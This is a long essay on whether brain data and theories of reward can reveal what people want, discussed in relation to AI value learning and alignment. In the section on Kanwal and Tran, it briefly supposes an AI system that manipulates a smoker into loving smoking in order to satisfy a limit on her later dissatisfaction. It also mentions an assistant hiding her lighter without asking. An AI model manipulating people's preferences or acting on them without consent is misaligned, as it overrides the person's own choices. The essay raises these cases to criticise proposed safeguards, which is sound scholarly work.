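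Brain data could have a larger advantage when reports are unavailable or when people have a reason to lie, as the smoker might when she tells her doctor that she wants to quit. But researchers would have to test the method on people whose true preferences they knew, and the two studies of passive viewing used ordinary goods that people had little reason to lie about.

### Forecasting a market from a small group

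Studies that forecast the behaviour of large groups have produced more surprising results. In 2012 Emily Falk and colleagues scanned about 30 smokers as they watched adverts from three campaigns for a telephone line that helps people quit. Activity in a medial prefrontal area ranked the campaigns correctly by how much they increased calls to the line, while the smokers' own judgements of which would work best did not. But there are only six ways to rank three campaigns, so a random ranking would have been right one time in six.

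Alexander Genevsky, Carolyn Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people while they decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted what each person would fund, but only activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast which projects would raise enough money from the public weeks later. The participants' choices and ratings did not forecast this. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study. In 2020, Lester Tong and colleagues reported a similar result for online videos. Among 36 people who watched 32 videos, brain activity in the first few seconds helped forecast each video's popularity on the internet, but how long people chose to watch did not.

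Knutson's explanation is that a choice has several components, some of which vary less from person to person than others. Suppose two people feel a flash of excitement about a folding bicycle, but one has no money and the other has nowhere to keep it. Neither backs the project, so judging by their choices, it will fail. If most people on the website feel the same excitement and don't have these obstacles, the two people's excitement predicts the outcome better than their choices do.

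A 2025 study by Genevsky, Tong and Knutson supports this account. They found that people's choices forecast the market well only when the participants resembled its customers, while activity in the nucleus accumbens helped forecast it even when they did not. This is probably the best evidence so far that brain data can improve forecasts. It also suggests that asking a more representative group could be a cheaper alternative. A scan often costs hundreds of pounds, and for the price of 30 scans a company could survey thousands of people.

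The samples are also smaller than they seem, because each product in a market forecast provides only one result, however many people the researchers scan. If brain activity and popularity have a correlation of 0.4 across 32 videos, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.66. Researchers can also choose between several brain areas, moments and measures of success, which makes it easier to find a combination that predicts success by chance. The repeated results for the nucleus accumbens make chance a less likely explanation, but most of them come from the same group of researchers.

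Even a perfect market forecast would not establish what people want. View counts measure how often people watched a video, not whether they were glad they did. A platform that selected videos by their effect on the nucleus accumbens could promote videos people aren't glad they watched, just as one that selected them by clicks could. Falk and colleagues' study is more encouraging, since many smokers who call the quitline would endorse that decision on reflection.

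### What an active brain region can show

A forecaster can use brain activity without knowing what it means. But someone who wants to infer a mental state from it, such as desire or fear, has to know how often the same activity occurs without that state. This kind of argument is called reverse inference. Bayes' rule shows what it requires:

P(state, given activity) = P(activity, given state) × P(state) / P(activity)

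In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack applied this rule to Broca's area, a region near the front of the brain that textbooks associate with language. He used a database of imaging experiments:

| Kind of experiment | Area active | Area not active |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 166 | 703 |
| Other | 199 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 19% of the language experiments and 8% of the others. If we start with a 50% chance that a task involves language, activity there raises the chance to only 69%. This is weak evidence, even though the area's link to language is among the best known between a brain region and a mental function.

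Inferring what someone likes from brain activity can be harder. In *Predictive Neural Coding of Reward Preference*, O'Doherty, Buchanan and colleagues (2006) had people choose repeatedly between four juices (blackcurrant, melon, grapefruit and carrot) and a tasteless liquid. They then scanned 13 people who saw five abstract pictures, each followed by a squirt of one of the liquids. As people learned what the pictures predicted, the ventral striatum came to respond strongly to the pictures for their favourite and least favourite liquids, and less to the picture for the liquid ranked in the middle.

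If the smoker's ventral striatum responds strongly to a picture of a cigarette, she might therefore be looking forward to smoking or dreading it. If both states produce the response equally often, seeing it should not change our minds about which is more likely. Measuring her pupils might not distinguish the two states either, because the participants' pupils widened before both their favourite and least favourite liquids.

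The midbrain gave a clearer result. Its response to the pictures rose steadily with preference, but preference rank explained only about 24% of the variation in responses. When the researchers replaced the choice-based ranking with pleasantness ratings, the result was no longer significant by their standard. The midbrain response may have more to do with choosing a drink than with enjoying it, but with 13 people, the loss of significance could easily reflect noise in the ratings.

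Researchers can improve on measuring a single brain region by training a statistical model to recognize patterns of activity across many regions. The model still needs labelled examples, such as scans of people who said they were craving a cigarette. If some of them were actually craving company or a break from work, the model will learn to mislabel those cravings in the same way.

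## Does predicting preferences in new situations require knowing how reward produces them?

An observer who knows what someone cares about and believes can often predict how she will react to something new, without knowing how reward produced her preferences. But that knowledge doesn't explain why she values some things for their own sake, or how her preferences will change once she has tried the new thing. Knowing how reward works could help with both, although the relevant theories are still largely conjecture.

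Suppose someone offers the smoker an e-cigarette, and she has never tried one. A model fitted to her past choices has no value for it. A modeller could instead value the separate features of a cigarette, but her choices may not reveal which feature matters. For example, a cigarette gives her nicotine and something to do with her hands, and suppose she has only ever chosen between a cigarette and nothing. These two models fit her choices equally well:

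| Model | Value of nicotine | Value of busy hands | Cigarette | Nicotine patch | Nicotine-free e-cigarette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

They make opposite predictions about the patch and the e-cigarette. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalization problem. Data about other people sometimes solve it, as when Spotify recommends a band that a listener has never heard. But such data are less reliable when a preference depends on someone's personal circumstances, and they don't exist for things that nobody has encountered. The problem also grows as machines become more capable. A program that only picks the next song has to model tastes in music, while one that could cause or prevent a new kind of catastrophe has to model much more.

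### Landowners and aeroplanes

Sotala illustrates the problem with a change in American law. Traditionally, a landowner controlled everything above the land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have let any landowner sue an airline for trespass. Congress declared the air a public highway, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because landowners lost little and a new kind of travel became possible. A model that recorded only that landowners wanted control of the air, and not why, could not have predicted that the change would seem acceptable.

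The details of the 1946 case support his point. The farmers who sued kept chickens near an airfield, and military planes flew so low over their land that many of the birds died of fright. The court decided that flights this low did violate the farmers' rights. Someone who knew that landowners mainly want to use and enjoy their land could have predicted both parts of the ruling. Still, a court's decision is only indirect evidence of what people value, and some landowners probably minded the planes far overhead.

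Sotala thinks his account of values as concepts with feelings attached can handle such cases. When several situations lead to similar rewards, a person forms a concept that covers them, and she reacts to a new situation according to the feelings attached to the concepts it falls under. The feelings can also spread, much as the lighter gained value from the cigarette. Someone afraid of snakes may start refusing trips to the zoo, and later become anxious whenever a friend might suggest one.

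Emotions can respond to situations that have never occurred before. Sotala quotes an example from the psychologists Ira Roseman and Craig Smith in which people learn to clone themselves, and a man who wants to do this believes he has lost the ability. He will feel sad because he believes he has lost something he valued, even though the loss is unlike any that people have suffered before.

To predict a preference, Sotala would have a machine first learn what a person finds rewarding and which concepts carry feelings for her. If the machine was still unsure how she would judge a new way of life, it could estimate how much reward she would get from living that way, and how much she would then come to value it. That estimate requires knowing how reward produces values and which values have become independent of their source. Suppose the smoker has come to enjoy her breaks outside because she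 smokes during them. The breaks will lose their appeal when she quits if she values them only as a chance to smoke, but not if she now values them for their own sake. Sotala distinguishes these cases but gives no rule for telling them apart in advance.

A person may not always have a single preference to predict. Sotala notes that when someone resolves one moral dilemma, the intuition she rejects may weaken and so affect how she resolves the next. She could then reach different conclusions by considering the same dilemmas in a different order. Sotala also acknowledges that his framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that it doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, a failing he also finds in the black-box model.

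### Inborn rewards and learned concepts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, has a more detailed theory of where the rewards come from. His 2024 essay *Neuroscience of human social instincts* divides the brain into two parts. The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts with little useful knowledge and learns throughout life. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that produce the rewards that train the learning subsystem, such as positive reward for eating when hungry and negative reward for pain.

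The theory has to explain how inborn circuits can respond to things that did not exist when those circuits evolved. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives the example of making an embarrassing mistake in front of a scientist you admire, which feels bad even though no gene can specify "scientist". Byrnes proposes that the learning part contains hundreds or thousands of circuits, which he calls thought assessors, that learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. A baby laughs when tickled because an inborn circuit detects slight danger in an otherwise safe situation. One assessor learns which situations lead to laughter, and those situations become more abstract as the child grows up, until a joke can have the same effect as tickling.

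When the smoker imagines using the e-cigarette, her assessors might predict a sweet taste, a sore throat and a disapproving look from her doctor. The steering part would combine these predictions with information about her body, such as how long she has gone without nicotine, and produce a signal that makes the idea seem good or bad. A similar process might explain why salt-hungry rats approach a lever they had always avoided. One circuit would predict the taste of salt, and another would detect that the body needs it.

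In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that people can get a reward or a punishment just by thinking. If the brain punished us only for seeing a large spider, we would feel better as soon as we shut our eyes, and would quickly learn that unseen spiders are harmless. Since this doesn't happen, he infers that the brain extends the punishment to the thought that a spider is nearby. He also argues that a desire lasts only while it predicts reward.

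The essay then applies the theory to social life. It proposes that one inborn circuit produces four kinds of reward, depending on whether a person sees someone as a friend or an enemy, and whether that someone is thinking about her:

| | The other person is not thinking about her | The other person is thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: the friend's happiness feels good and the friend's suffering feels bad | Approval: it feels good when the friend likes or admires her |
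| Enemy | Schadenfreude: the enemy's suffering feels good | Provocation: it feels good to pick a fight |

Suppose the smoker's cough makes her friend feel bad by 3 units. Helping her quit would remove the feeling but take effort worth 2, while avoiding her would remove it with a drawback worth only 1. The friend will avoid her. A model in which the friend simply wants her to be well would not predict this, because avoiding her would not improve her health. If visibly helping her also brings approval worth 2, the approval offsets the effort and the friend will help. The theory therefore predicts that people will turn away from suffering more often when they can do so easily and unobserved.

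These predictions are plausible, but they don't test the theory very well. People already knew that others look away from suffering, and Byrnes chose his four kinds of reward partly to explain familiar behaviour. In the discussion of a second essay, *Social drives 2*, a reader objected that a desire for approval can't explain how people first came to punish those who break social rules. No one would expect approval for punishing a rule-breaker until doing so was already common. Byrnes replied that people first became angry with those who made their lives worse, and observers then learned to treat such anger as a sign of what a person values. This may be right, but it relies on a mechanism he hadn't worked out in detail. He also said that, as far as he knows, scientists haven't yet identified the neurons that would represent friends and enemies.

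The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to the theory, and its author had proposed something similar in 2016, but it describes the theory as "far from validated in its details". It cites good evidence that the hypothalamus influences social behaviour in mice, including a circuit that makes isolation unpleasant. It also reports that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we might expect if evolution had built many specialised rewards there.

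The most relevant evidence comes from young songbirds, which memorise an adult's song and practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory, so a reward signal can depend on something an animal has learned. This supports one part of Byrnes's theory, but it doesn't show that people have thought assessors or that one circuit produces all four social rewards. His broadest claim, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), is that every human desire, even for compassion or justice, comes directly or indirectly from the brain's reward function, but this is still a conjecture.

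Beren Millidge, another researcher who applies theories of the brain to AI, gives culture a larger role. In his account, which he calls speculative, human values are mainly concepts that people learn from language. Once people have enough food and shelter, strong inborn rewards are too rare to guide most decisions, so people ask what they *should* do and rely on ideas from their culture. Feelings also spread between ideas that people often hear together, even if the ideas aren't logically connected. If the smoker's favourite politicians keep praising e-cigarettes, she may come to like e-cigarettes more without learning anything new about them. To predict this, an observer would need to know what she reads and hears, but little about her inborn drives.

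### Inferring one preference from another

De Font-Reaulx thinks the problem has a simpler solution. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, although he has never met the cousin or seen the cousin around scorpions. He infers this from things that almost everyone values, such as staying healthy. People want many things because they expect those things to lead to others they want, so an observer can infer unknown preferences from known ones.

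His formula for the value of an outcome o is:

V(o) = r(o) + sum of Impact(o, x) over the outcomes x that o affects

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. In slightly plainer notation, the impact is:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) · P(x if o) + V(not x) · P(not x if o)] − [V(x) · P(x if not o) + V(not x) · P(not x if not o)]

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs about what o would cause. In his example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. Suppose flu is worth −10 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. The impact of vaccination is then −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. If she learned she was already immune, the impact would drop to 0, even though being vaccinated would leave her just as healthy as before.

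An observer who sees Miriam get vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and then predict that she will keep away from a colleague who has it. De Font-Reaulx objects that an observer using inverse reinforcement learning might instead infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, which would give no basis for predicting whether she will avoid the colleague.

He says that neuroscience gives "overwhelming empirical support" to the idea that minds calculate expected value in this way. But his method uses no brain measurements, and people could predict each other's feelings about scorpions long before brain scans existed. The method assumes that people's preferences fit together rationally, which isn't always true. For the rat with the poisoned cheese, it would give the planned value of −5 and miss the stored value that makes the rat press the lever.

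A more serious limitation is that the formula takes r as given. It can explain someone's desire to protect a forest by her desire for tigers to survive, but it can't explain why she cares about tigers. The scorpion example is easy because nearly everyone values being healthy. An observer who didn't know what a person values for its own sake would have to learn it from her behaviour or reports, or from a theory of how such values arise.

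### Predicting whether she will like the e-cigarette

Both approaches can help to predict what the smoker will do with the e-cigarette. Suppose she thinks that switching would cut her risk of lung disease from 20% to 5%, and that lung disease is worth −20 to her. She also enjoys the company of other smokers during breaks, which is worth 5, and expects to have it 90% of the time if she keeps smoking but only 50% if she switches. De Font-Reaulx's formula gives:

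health: (−20 × 0.05) − (−20 × 0.20) = 3

company: (5 × 0.50) − (5 × 0.90) = −2

value of switching = r + 3 − 2 = r + 1

She should switch unless she dislikes the e-cigarette itself by more than 1, relative to a cigarette. If her doctor convinces her that it is just as harmful as smoking, the value falls to r − 2 at once. Neither prediction requires a theory of reward. Byrnes's theory could also be used to make them, since her thoughts about her lungs and her friends would affect how good the idea of switching seemed. But an observer would have to work out how each thought led to reward, which is much harder than asking why she smokes.

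Knowing how reward works matters more for estimating r. The observer could ask which flavours she likes, but knowing that people are born liking sweet tastes and disliking bitter ones helps even without asking. Knowing how reward works matters still more for predicting what she will want after a month. Suppose she tries two liquids that taste the same, not knowing that only one contains nicotine. Her reasons for using them are identical, so the formula assigns them the same value. But if nicotine adds to the prediction error, the liquid that contains it will end up with a higher stored value. She will probably reach for that one more often, and may not be able to explain why.

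A modeller doesn't need brain measurements to include this effect, because the behaviour of people who already use nicotine would reveal it. The strongest case for using biology is a new drug that no one has used. If animal tests showed that the drug greatly strengthened the dopamine signal, that would be some warning that people might come to seek it more than they enjoyed it. Their past choices and stated reasons couldn't provide that warning.

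### Preferences that change without a prize

An experiment called cue-approach training changes people's preferences without giving them a reward or a reason. In 2014 Tom Schonberg and colleagues asked hungry people to bid for snacks to measure how much they valued each one. The participants then saw pictures of the snacks one at a time. For about a quarter of the snacks, a tone sounded and they had to press a button before the picture disappeared. They didn't receive food or money for pressing it.

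After the training, people chose between snacks they had originally valued similarly. When they valued both snacks highly, they chose the one that had come with the tone about 60% of the time or more, compared with the 50% expected if the training had no effect. After the longest training, the effect was still present two months later. A model fitted to their bids would not predict this change. De Font-Reaulx's formula would not predict it either, because people learned nothing from the tone about what eating the snack would lead to.

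In 2016 Akram Bakkour and colleagues found that the effect remained when people made their choices with eye movements, so the participants hadn't just formed a habit of pressing a button. The effect disappeared if people knew in advance which snacks required a press, or if the tone sounded as soon as the picture appeared. The researchers concluded that people must pay close attention to the snack as they prepare to respond. In 2018 Tom Salomon and colleagues reported results from 255 people in ten groups. The training also worked with faces and abstract patterns, and even with an unpleasant cue in place of the tone, but it didn't make people prefer unpleasant pictures.

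One way to model these results is to assume that attention multiplies the value something already has. Suppose it multiplies values by 1.2, and β is 1 in the softmax formula:

| Original value | Value after training | Chance of choosing it over an untrained equal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 52% |
| −1 | −1.2 | 45% |

If the training instead added a reward of 0.4 to everything, the chance would be 60% in every row. Multiplication fits better with the finding that training did not make unpleasant pictures more appealing, and with Schonberg's finding that the effect was weaker for snacks people valued less.

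Someone who traces every preference to reward can reply that the reward was internal. Byrnes treats reward as a signal in the brain rather than a thing in the world, so responding just in time might produce it. This could also explain why predictable presses didn't work, since a fully expected success produces no prediction error. The training's failure with unpleasant pictures is harder to explain, because they should have gained value from the same success. The theory could still be right that the original liking for the snacks came from reward, with attention only strengthening it. But if its supporters can assume a hidden reward whenever a preference changes, no change in preference can count against the theory until someone can measure that reward separately.

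## Which of a person's conflicting preferences count as what the person wants?

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have proposed several rules for deciding which of a person's conflicting preferences count as what she wants, but each sometimes gives answers that few people would accept. Some rules pick out one process in her mind, such as planning or pleasure. Others are based on what she would endorse after reflection, or on the view that no single ranking describes what she cares about. Behaviour can't show which rule is right, but the arguments for them depend partly on claims about how the mind works, which brain research could test.

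### Planned values

In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser suggested that a person's planned values alone might determine what she wants. He thought he might, on reflection, accept an extrapolation of his planned values as his own and reject stored values and Pavlovian responses as the output of "dumb systems" that evolved because they needed little computation. By this rule, the rat wants to avoid the poisoned cheese, and the stored value of 10 doesn't count.

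Muehlhauser hoped this would help with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for a machine that acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Such a machine would be much easier to specify if people had a coherent utility function among their conflicting processes. Yudkowsky distrusted the idea because it was so convenient. He imagined someone discovering later that love and friendship were in the other two processes.

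Whether he was right to worry depends on the contents of the processes that need less computation. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan, whose work Muehlhauser drew on, points out that the three processes could lead to different choices even if they all served the same utility function. In that case, ignoring stored values would lose only some out-of-date estimates. But suppose a man feels a warmth worth 8 whenever he sees an old friend, while his planning values the friend at 1, for help with moving house. A machine that used only his planned values would replace the friend with a removal firm worth 2, and the man would lose the warmth.

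One reader of the essay described a moral version of this. When he considered only the arithmetic, he seemed to have no objection to killing a million people to save a million and ten. An automatic aversion seemed to be what stopped him. He called this weak evidence because it came from introspection, but it shows how a machine that discarded automatic reactions might lose a moral objection like his.

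Another reader asked where planning gets its goals, which the formula from de Font-Reaulx also leaves unexplained. If Byrnes is right that inborn circuits outside the planning system supply the rewards, a planner cut off from those circuits could predict a friend's visit in detail but have no reason to look forward to it. A person could still reject a particular stored value as out of date, but she would lose her goals if she rejected everything outside planning.

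Muehlhauser acknowledged that no one knew whether planning uses anything like a coherent utility function. He favoured planning because he expected to endorse it on reflection. If he decided on reflection that the warmth mattered, he would have the same reason to favour it.

### Pleasure

Sotala conjectures that "liking" matters more than "wanting", based on the intuition that "wanting" alone can resemble a compulsion. Someone who washes her hands forty times a day may feel driven to do it but not enjoy it, and be glad to lose the urge. A related worry, from a comment on Muehlhauser's essay, is that people may not enjoy a world built to their plans if they get much of their fun from things they do on instinct.

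But a rule that favours pleasure could also count against the smoker's wish to quit, because she won't enjoy her first few weeks without cigarettes. Sotala can reply that his theory concerns the feelings attached to concepts, and that the idea of being a non-smoker may feel good to her even while going without cigarettes feels bad. But the idea of a cigarette may also feel good to her, even if she doesn't enjoy smoking it.

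In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Many people say they wouldn't plug in for life, because they want to have friends and write books, not just feel as if they do. *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, a 2021 conference poster by Patrick Butlin, treats the example as a warning against giving machines a target that resembles pleasure. The example is a good objection to measuring what people want by how much pleasure they get, but a weaker one to Sotala's theory, since someone can like the idea of real friends and dislike the idea of simulated ones.

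### What the reward system responds to

Gordon Worley, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2020 that values are whatever goes into the process that generates decisions. His best guess was that this input is valence, meaning how good or bad something feels. If the brain rates cigarettes, friends and resolutions on one scale of valence, a scientist who could read that scale would not have to assume as much about which of the smoker's actions were mistakes.

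Critics reply that even if the brain uses a single scale, the scale isn't what people want. A shopper who compares the value of bread and coal in pounds doesn't want pounds. On this view, wants belong to a higher level of description, one that includes a person's friends, job and plan to quit smoking. Two people with the same kind of brain signal can also learn to want different things. Someone raised on an extremely pleasant drug might want little else, while most people who grew up without it would refuse it. To find out what either wants, an observer would have to look at what they had learned, which again means interpreting their behaviour.

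Charlie Steiner, who also works on AI safety, makes a similar point about heroin. Heroin would strongly excite his reward system, but he doesn't prefer it. Some learning systems have a "critic", which estimates value and trains an "actor", which chooses actions. Steiner argues that his refusal of heroin is stored in the actor, as a result of the life he has led. A scientist who studied only his reward circuits would therefore miss it. If he became addicted, his preference would change, and the actor would store the new one.

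A defender of the reward system can reply that it also responds to thoughts. Suppose the thought of a heroin high is worth 10 to Steiner and the thought of addiction is worth −40. Heroin then has a planned value of −30, even though an actual dose would produce a reward of 100. His reward system produced the −40, so it helped him refuse.

This reply seems right, but it means we have to choose between the system's response to the thought of something and its response to the thing itself. For heroin, most people would trust the response to the thought, but for a child who refuses to try olives because they look slimy, they would trust the response to the taste. We can't choose by comparing the sizes of the responses, because the choice depends on what we think of taking heroin and tasting olives as ways of changing someone's mind.

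### Desire as a kind of reward

Philosophers have long disagreed about what a desire is. On one common theory, wanting tea is being disposed to do whatever you believe will get you tea. On another, it is being disposed to feel pleased when you get it. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that these dispositions are typical effects of a desire, and that to want tea is to treat having tea as a reward, in the sense that representing yourself as having it drives learning from reward.

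Schroeder's theory explains why desire, action and pleasure usually occur together but don't always. A completely paralysed man may still want his team to win, although he can do nothing to help, and a woman with severe depression may want her children to be happy, although she feels no pleasure when they are. The theory also suggests how to interpret the reward signal that heroin triggers. If the drug triggers it by acting directly on neurons, the person isn't necessarily treating anything as a reward, so the signal alone doesn't show that she wants the drug.

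An obvious objection to Schroeder's theory is that we can imagine a creature that protects its young, grieves when they die and plans for their future, but never learns from reward. It would seem odd to say that this creature doesn't want its young to live. Schroeder's supporters can reply that the theory describes what desires turned out to be in creatures like us, much as chemists discovered what water is made of. But even if the theory is correct, it can't settle the smoker's conflict, because she may treat both having a cigarette and being a non-smoker as rewards, and she would then want both.

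Theories that link desire to pleasure differ on which explains the other. Declan Smithies has suggested reducing desire to pleasure and displeasure. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, instead argues, roughly, that a sensation is pleasant because the person wants it for its own sake while she is having it. The evidence that rats can "want" something more without "liking" it more is a problem for a simple version of Smithies's idea, although a supporter could reply that going without the reward is unpleasant. Heathwood can accept the evidence more easily, because the smoker may be drawn to a cigarette before she lights it but not want the sensation for its own sake while smoking.

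### Reward as evidence

A more cautious proposal treats reward as evidence of what a person values. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the brain models the world as if it contained something called "my values", and learns about them from reward. Like other evidence, reward can mislead. In their example, someone feels disgust at the thought of eating escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae. If she knows she has a built-in aversion to putting insects in her mouth, she can attribute the disgust to that aversion and not to her values.

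The same reasoning applies to nicotine. Suppose the smoker is initially 50% sure that she values smoking. If she does, a cigarette is certain to produce a reward signal. If she doesn't, she thinks there is a 10% chance that something else will produce one. She smokes and gets the signal, so the probability that she values smoking becomes:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%

She then learns that nicotine would produce this signal whatever she valued. The 10% becomes 100%, and the probability returns to:

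0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 50%

She can no longer learn anything about her values from the signal. On this account, knowing how nicotine affects the brain helps her interpret her own feelings.

Critics question whether a person has underlying values to learn about. One commenter objected that if you try a dish and find it disappointing, you learn something about the dish but nothing about your values. On this view, a teenager who grows out of an ideology has changed his values, not discovered what he valued all along.

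Wentworth replied by comparing a person's values to a computer-generated apple on television, which doesn't exist anywhere else. Viewers can still learn about the apple and predict, for instance, that a spot on it will still be there in a minute. If half the screen turns blue, they will conclude that the television is faulty, not that the apple has turned blue. Rewards can similarly show a consistent pattern that we call a person's values, and she can recognise when something interferes with it. If the pattern gradually changes, she can say that her values have changed.

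Another commenter accepted the analogy but pointed out that, without a real apple, there is no basis for calling the blue screen a fault. Someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless when she is ill could say that illness distorts her rewards, or that she values singing only while healthy. Both descriptions fit every reward she has ever had. Similarly, some people find it obvious that they care about the world outside their own experience, while others would gladly enter Nozick's experience machine if they could forget they were in it. The two groups could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about which rewards to discount.

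This is a serious problem for the nicotine calculation, which assumes that valuing smoking is separate from responding to nicotine. A smoker could reply that she values precisely the feeling nicotine gives her.

### Choices without mistakes

In 2009, Bernheim and Rangel, the economists who proposed the "hot" and "cold" modes of addiction, suggested a way to judge how well off people are without identifying what they want. In its simplest form, the method ranks one option above another if the person never chooses the second when both are available.

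Suppose the smoker never takes a stale cigarette when she could have a fresh one. The rule then ranks fresh cigarettes above stale ones. But she smokes when the lighter is in view and not when it is hidden, so the rule leaves smoking and not smoking unranked, which avoids ranking them wrongly. To rank more options, an economist has to discard some choices as mistakes, and Bernheim and Rangel allow the use of evidence from psychology and neuroscience to identify them. They mention American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road, a mistake that doesn't show they want to be hit by a car.

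The visitors are an easy case because they have misjudged a fact. If the lighter distorts the smoker's forecast of pleasure, she has also misjudged a fact, and an economist can discard her choice. But if her forecast is right, she knows what she is choosing, and an economist can call her choice a mistake only by assuming that the lighter shouldn't influence it. Brain research might show whether the lighter distorts her forecast, but it couldn't justify that assumption.

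### What she endorses on reflection

Another possible rule is to go by which desires a person wants to have. Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who desires a drug but also desires not to desire it. He compared this addict with one who is happy to be addicted and one who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. All three may take the drug equally often, but the unwilling addict sides against his craving, and Frankfurt thought this made the craving, in an important sense, not his own. If the smoker is like the unwilling addict, her desire to quit counts as what she wants.

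The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still just a desire. If the wish to quit needs a higher-order wish to give it authority, that wish will need another, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one of her desires. This describes how people often resolve such conflicts, but it doesn't explain why a decisive commitment should count for more than a strong and lasting love she has never thought about.

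Reflection seems to go wrong in Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, although he was taught that he should turn Jim in. When he thinks it over, he sides with what he was taught and blames himself for being weak. On Frankfurt's rule, Huck's sympathy for Jim isn't truly his, but most readers think his sympathy shows what he cares about better than his principles do.

Reflection may also fail to give a single answer. In a discussion of Muehlhauser's essay, a commenter imagined Kelly, who can't stop thinking about pickle milkshakes but would find one disgusting. A wiser Kelly might want someone to warn her, remove the craving, or find a similar drink she would enjoy. She might also want to change her sense of taste, or just drink the milkshake and learn from it. Each option would resolve the conflict between what she wants and what she likes, but they would leave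 her with different preferences.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to make the rule precise enough for AI systems that influence people over long periods. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, and acknowledge that it is unclear which layer should have authority. They then propose limits on what a system may do to a person. One is that she must not be too dissatisfied when she looks back:

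dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by her preferences at the end ≤ a set limit

A system that spent a year persuading the smoker to love smoking could easily meet this condition, because by the end she would have no complaints. Another of their limits applies to conflict between the layers, such as when her short-term wants alone would make her smoke on 90% of evenings and her identity alone on 10%. A system could close this gap equally well by weakening her craving or her wish to quit.

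Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on manipulation and on how far a system may shift someone's preferences. These limits would help, but a good programme for quitting smoking shifts preferences too. Kanwal and Tran note that public health workers think it legitimate to try to change preferences for smoking, because addiction and misinformation help to produce them. This is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about which causes make a preference less worth respecting, and we can't get that judgement from the smoker's later approval.

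### Values that no ranking captures

All these rules assume that a person has a correct ranking of her options. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that sometimes she doesn't. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy where she may become very poor and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not find them equally good.

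A small improvement to one option can show whether she values the two equally. If she does, a utility function would give them the same number, say 5. Adding a bonus worth 0.1 to the move would raise it to 5.1, and she should then prefer to go. If she is still undecided, no pair of numbers describes her attitude, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap.

Some evidence suggests that such gaps are common. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a 2019 study by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which about half the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference. We would expect this if many people's preferences were incomplete, although choices alone can't rule out other kinds of uncertainty.

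Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people build preferences from their values in three stages. People first evaluate each option by separate standards, such as health or loyalty, then weigh these evaluations against each other where they can, and finally decide. The smoker might rate a cigarette as bad for her health but good for company and relief. If she weighs these one way at noon and another way at nine in the evening, there may be no further fact about which weighing reveals what she wants.

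This account also explains why her reasons matter. Her friend learns very little from "I want to smoke", but can learn from "I want to be able to run around with my daughter" why she wants to quit, which helps predict how she would feel about an e-cigarette. Li reports a similar argument by Joe Edelman and colleagues (2025), who warn that a machine given only preferences, without the reasons for them, might treat the results of manipulation or addiction as norms. Richer descriptions of values would include a justification. But people can be good at justifying desires that have other causes, and someone has to decide which justifications are good enough.

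Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than try to satisfy a person's preferences. A good assistant might remind the smoker of her plan to quit but not hide her lighter without asking. This approach could work well without anyone deciding what she really wants. But the same question arises whenever she gives conflicting instructions, because the assistant then needs a standard for choosing which one to follow.

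### A mind with two sets of values

Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) describes a toy agent for which these rules give different answers. Its conscious part, which Dai calls the slave, makes plans and acts on them. Its unconscious part, the master, has its own preferences and can reward the slave, punish it and change what it cares about.

For illustration, suppose the unconscious part seeks only status. When the agent is 20, it makes the conscious part care about helping the poor, because the agent's friends admire that. When the agent is 50 and has richer friends, it makes the conscious part care about opera instead. Now suppose a machine offers the 20-year-old a choice of two gifts to a charity for the poor:

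| Gift | Help for the poor | Status for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 10 | 0 |
| In the agent's name | 6 | 8 |

A machine that follows the agent's planned values will make the anonymous gift. One that follows what the agent's rewards promote over its lifetime will make the gift in the agent's name. One that follows what the agent would endorse on reflection will first have to tell the agent about the unconscious part. The agent might be horrified and ask for help to keep caring about the poor, which favours the anonymous gift, or it might decide that it had only ever wanted admiration, which favours the gift in its name.

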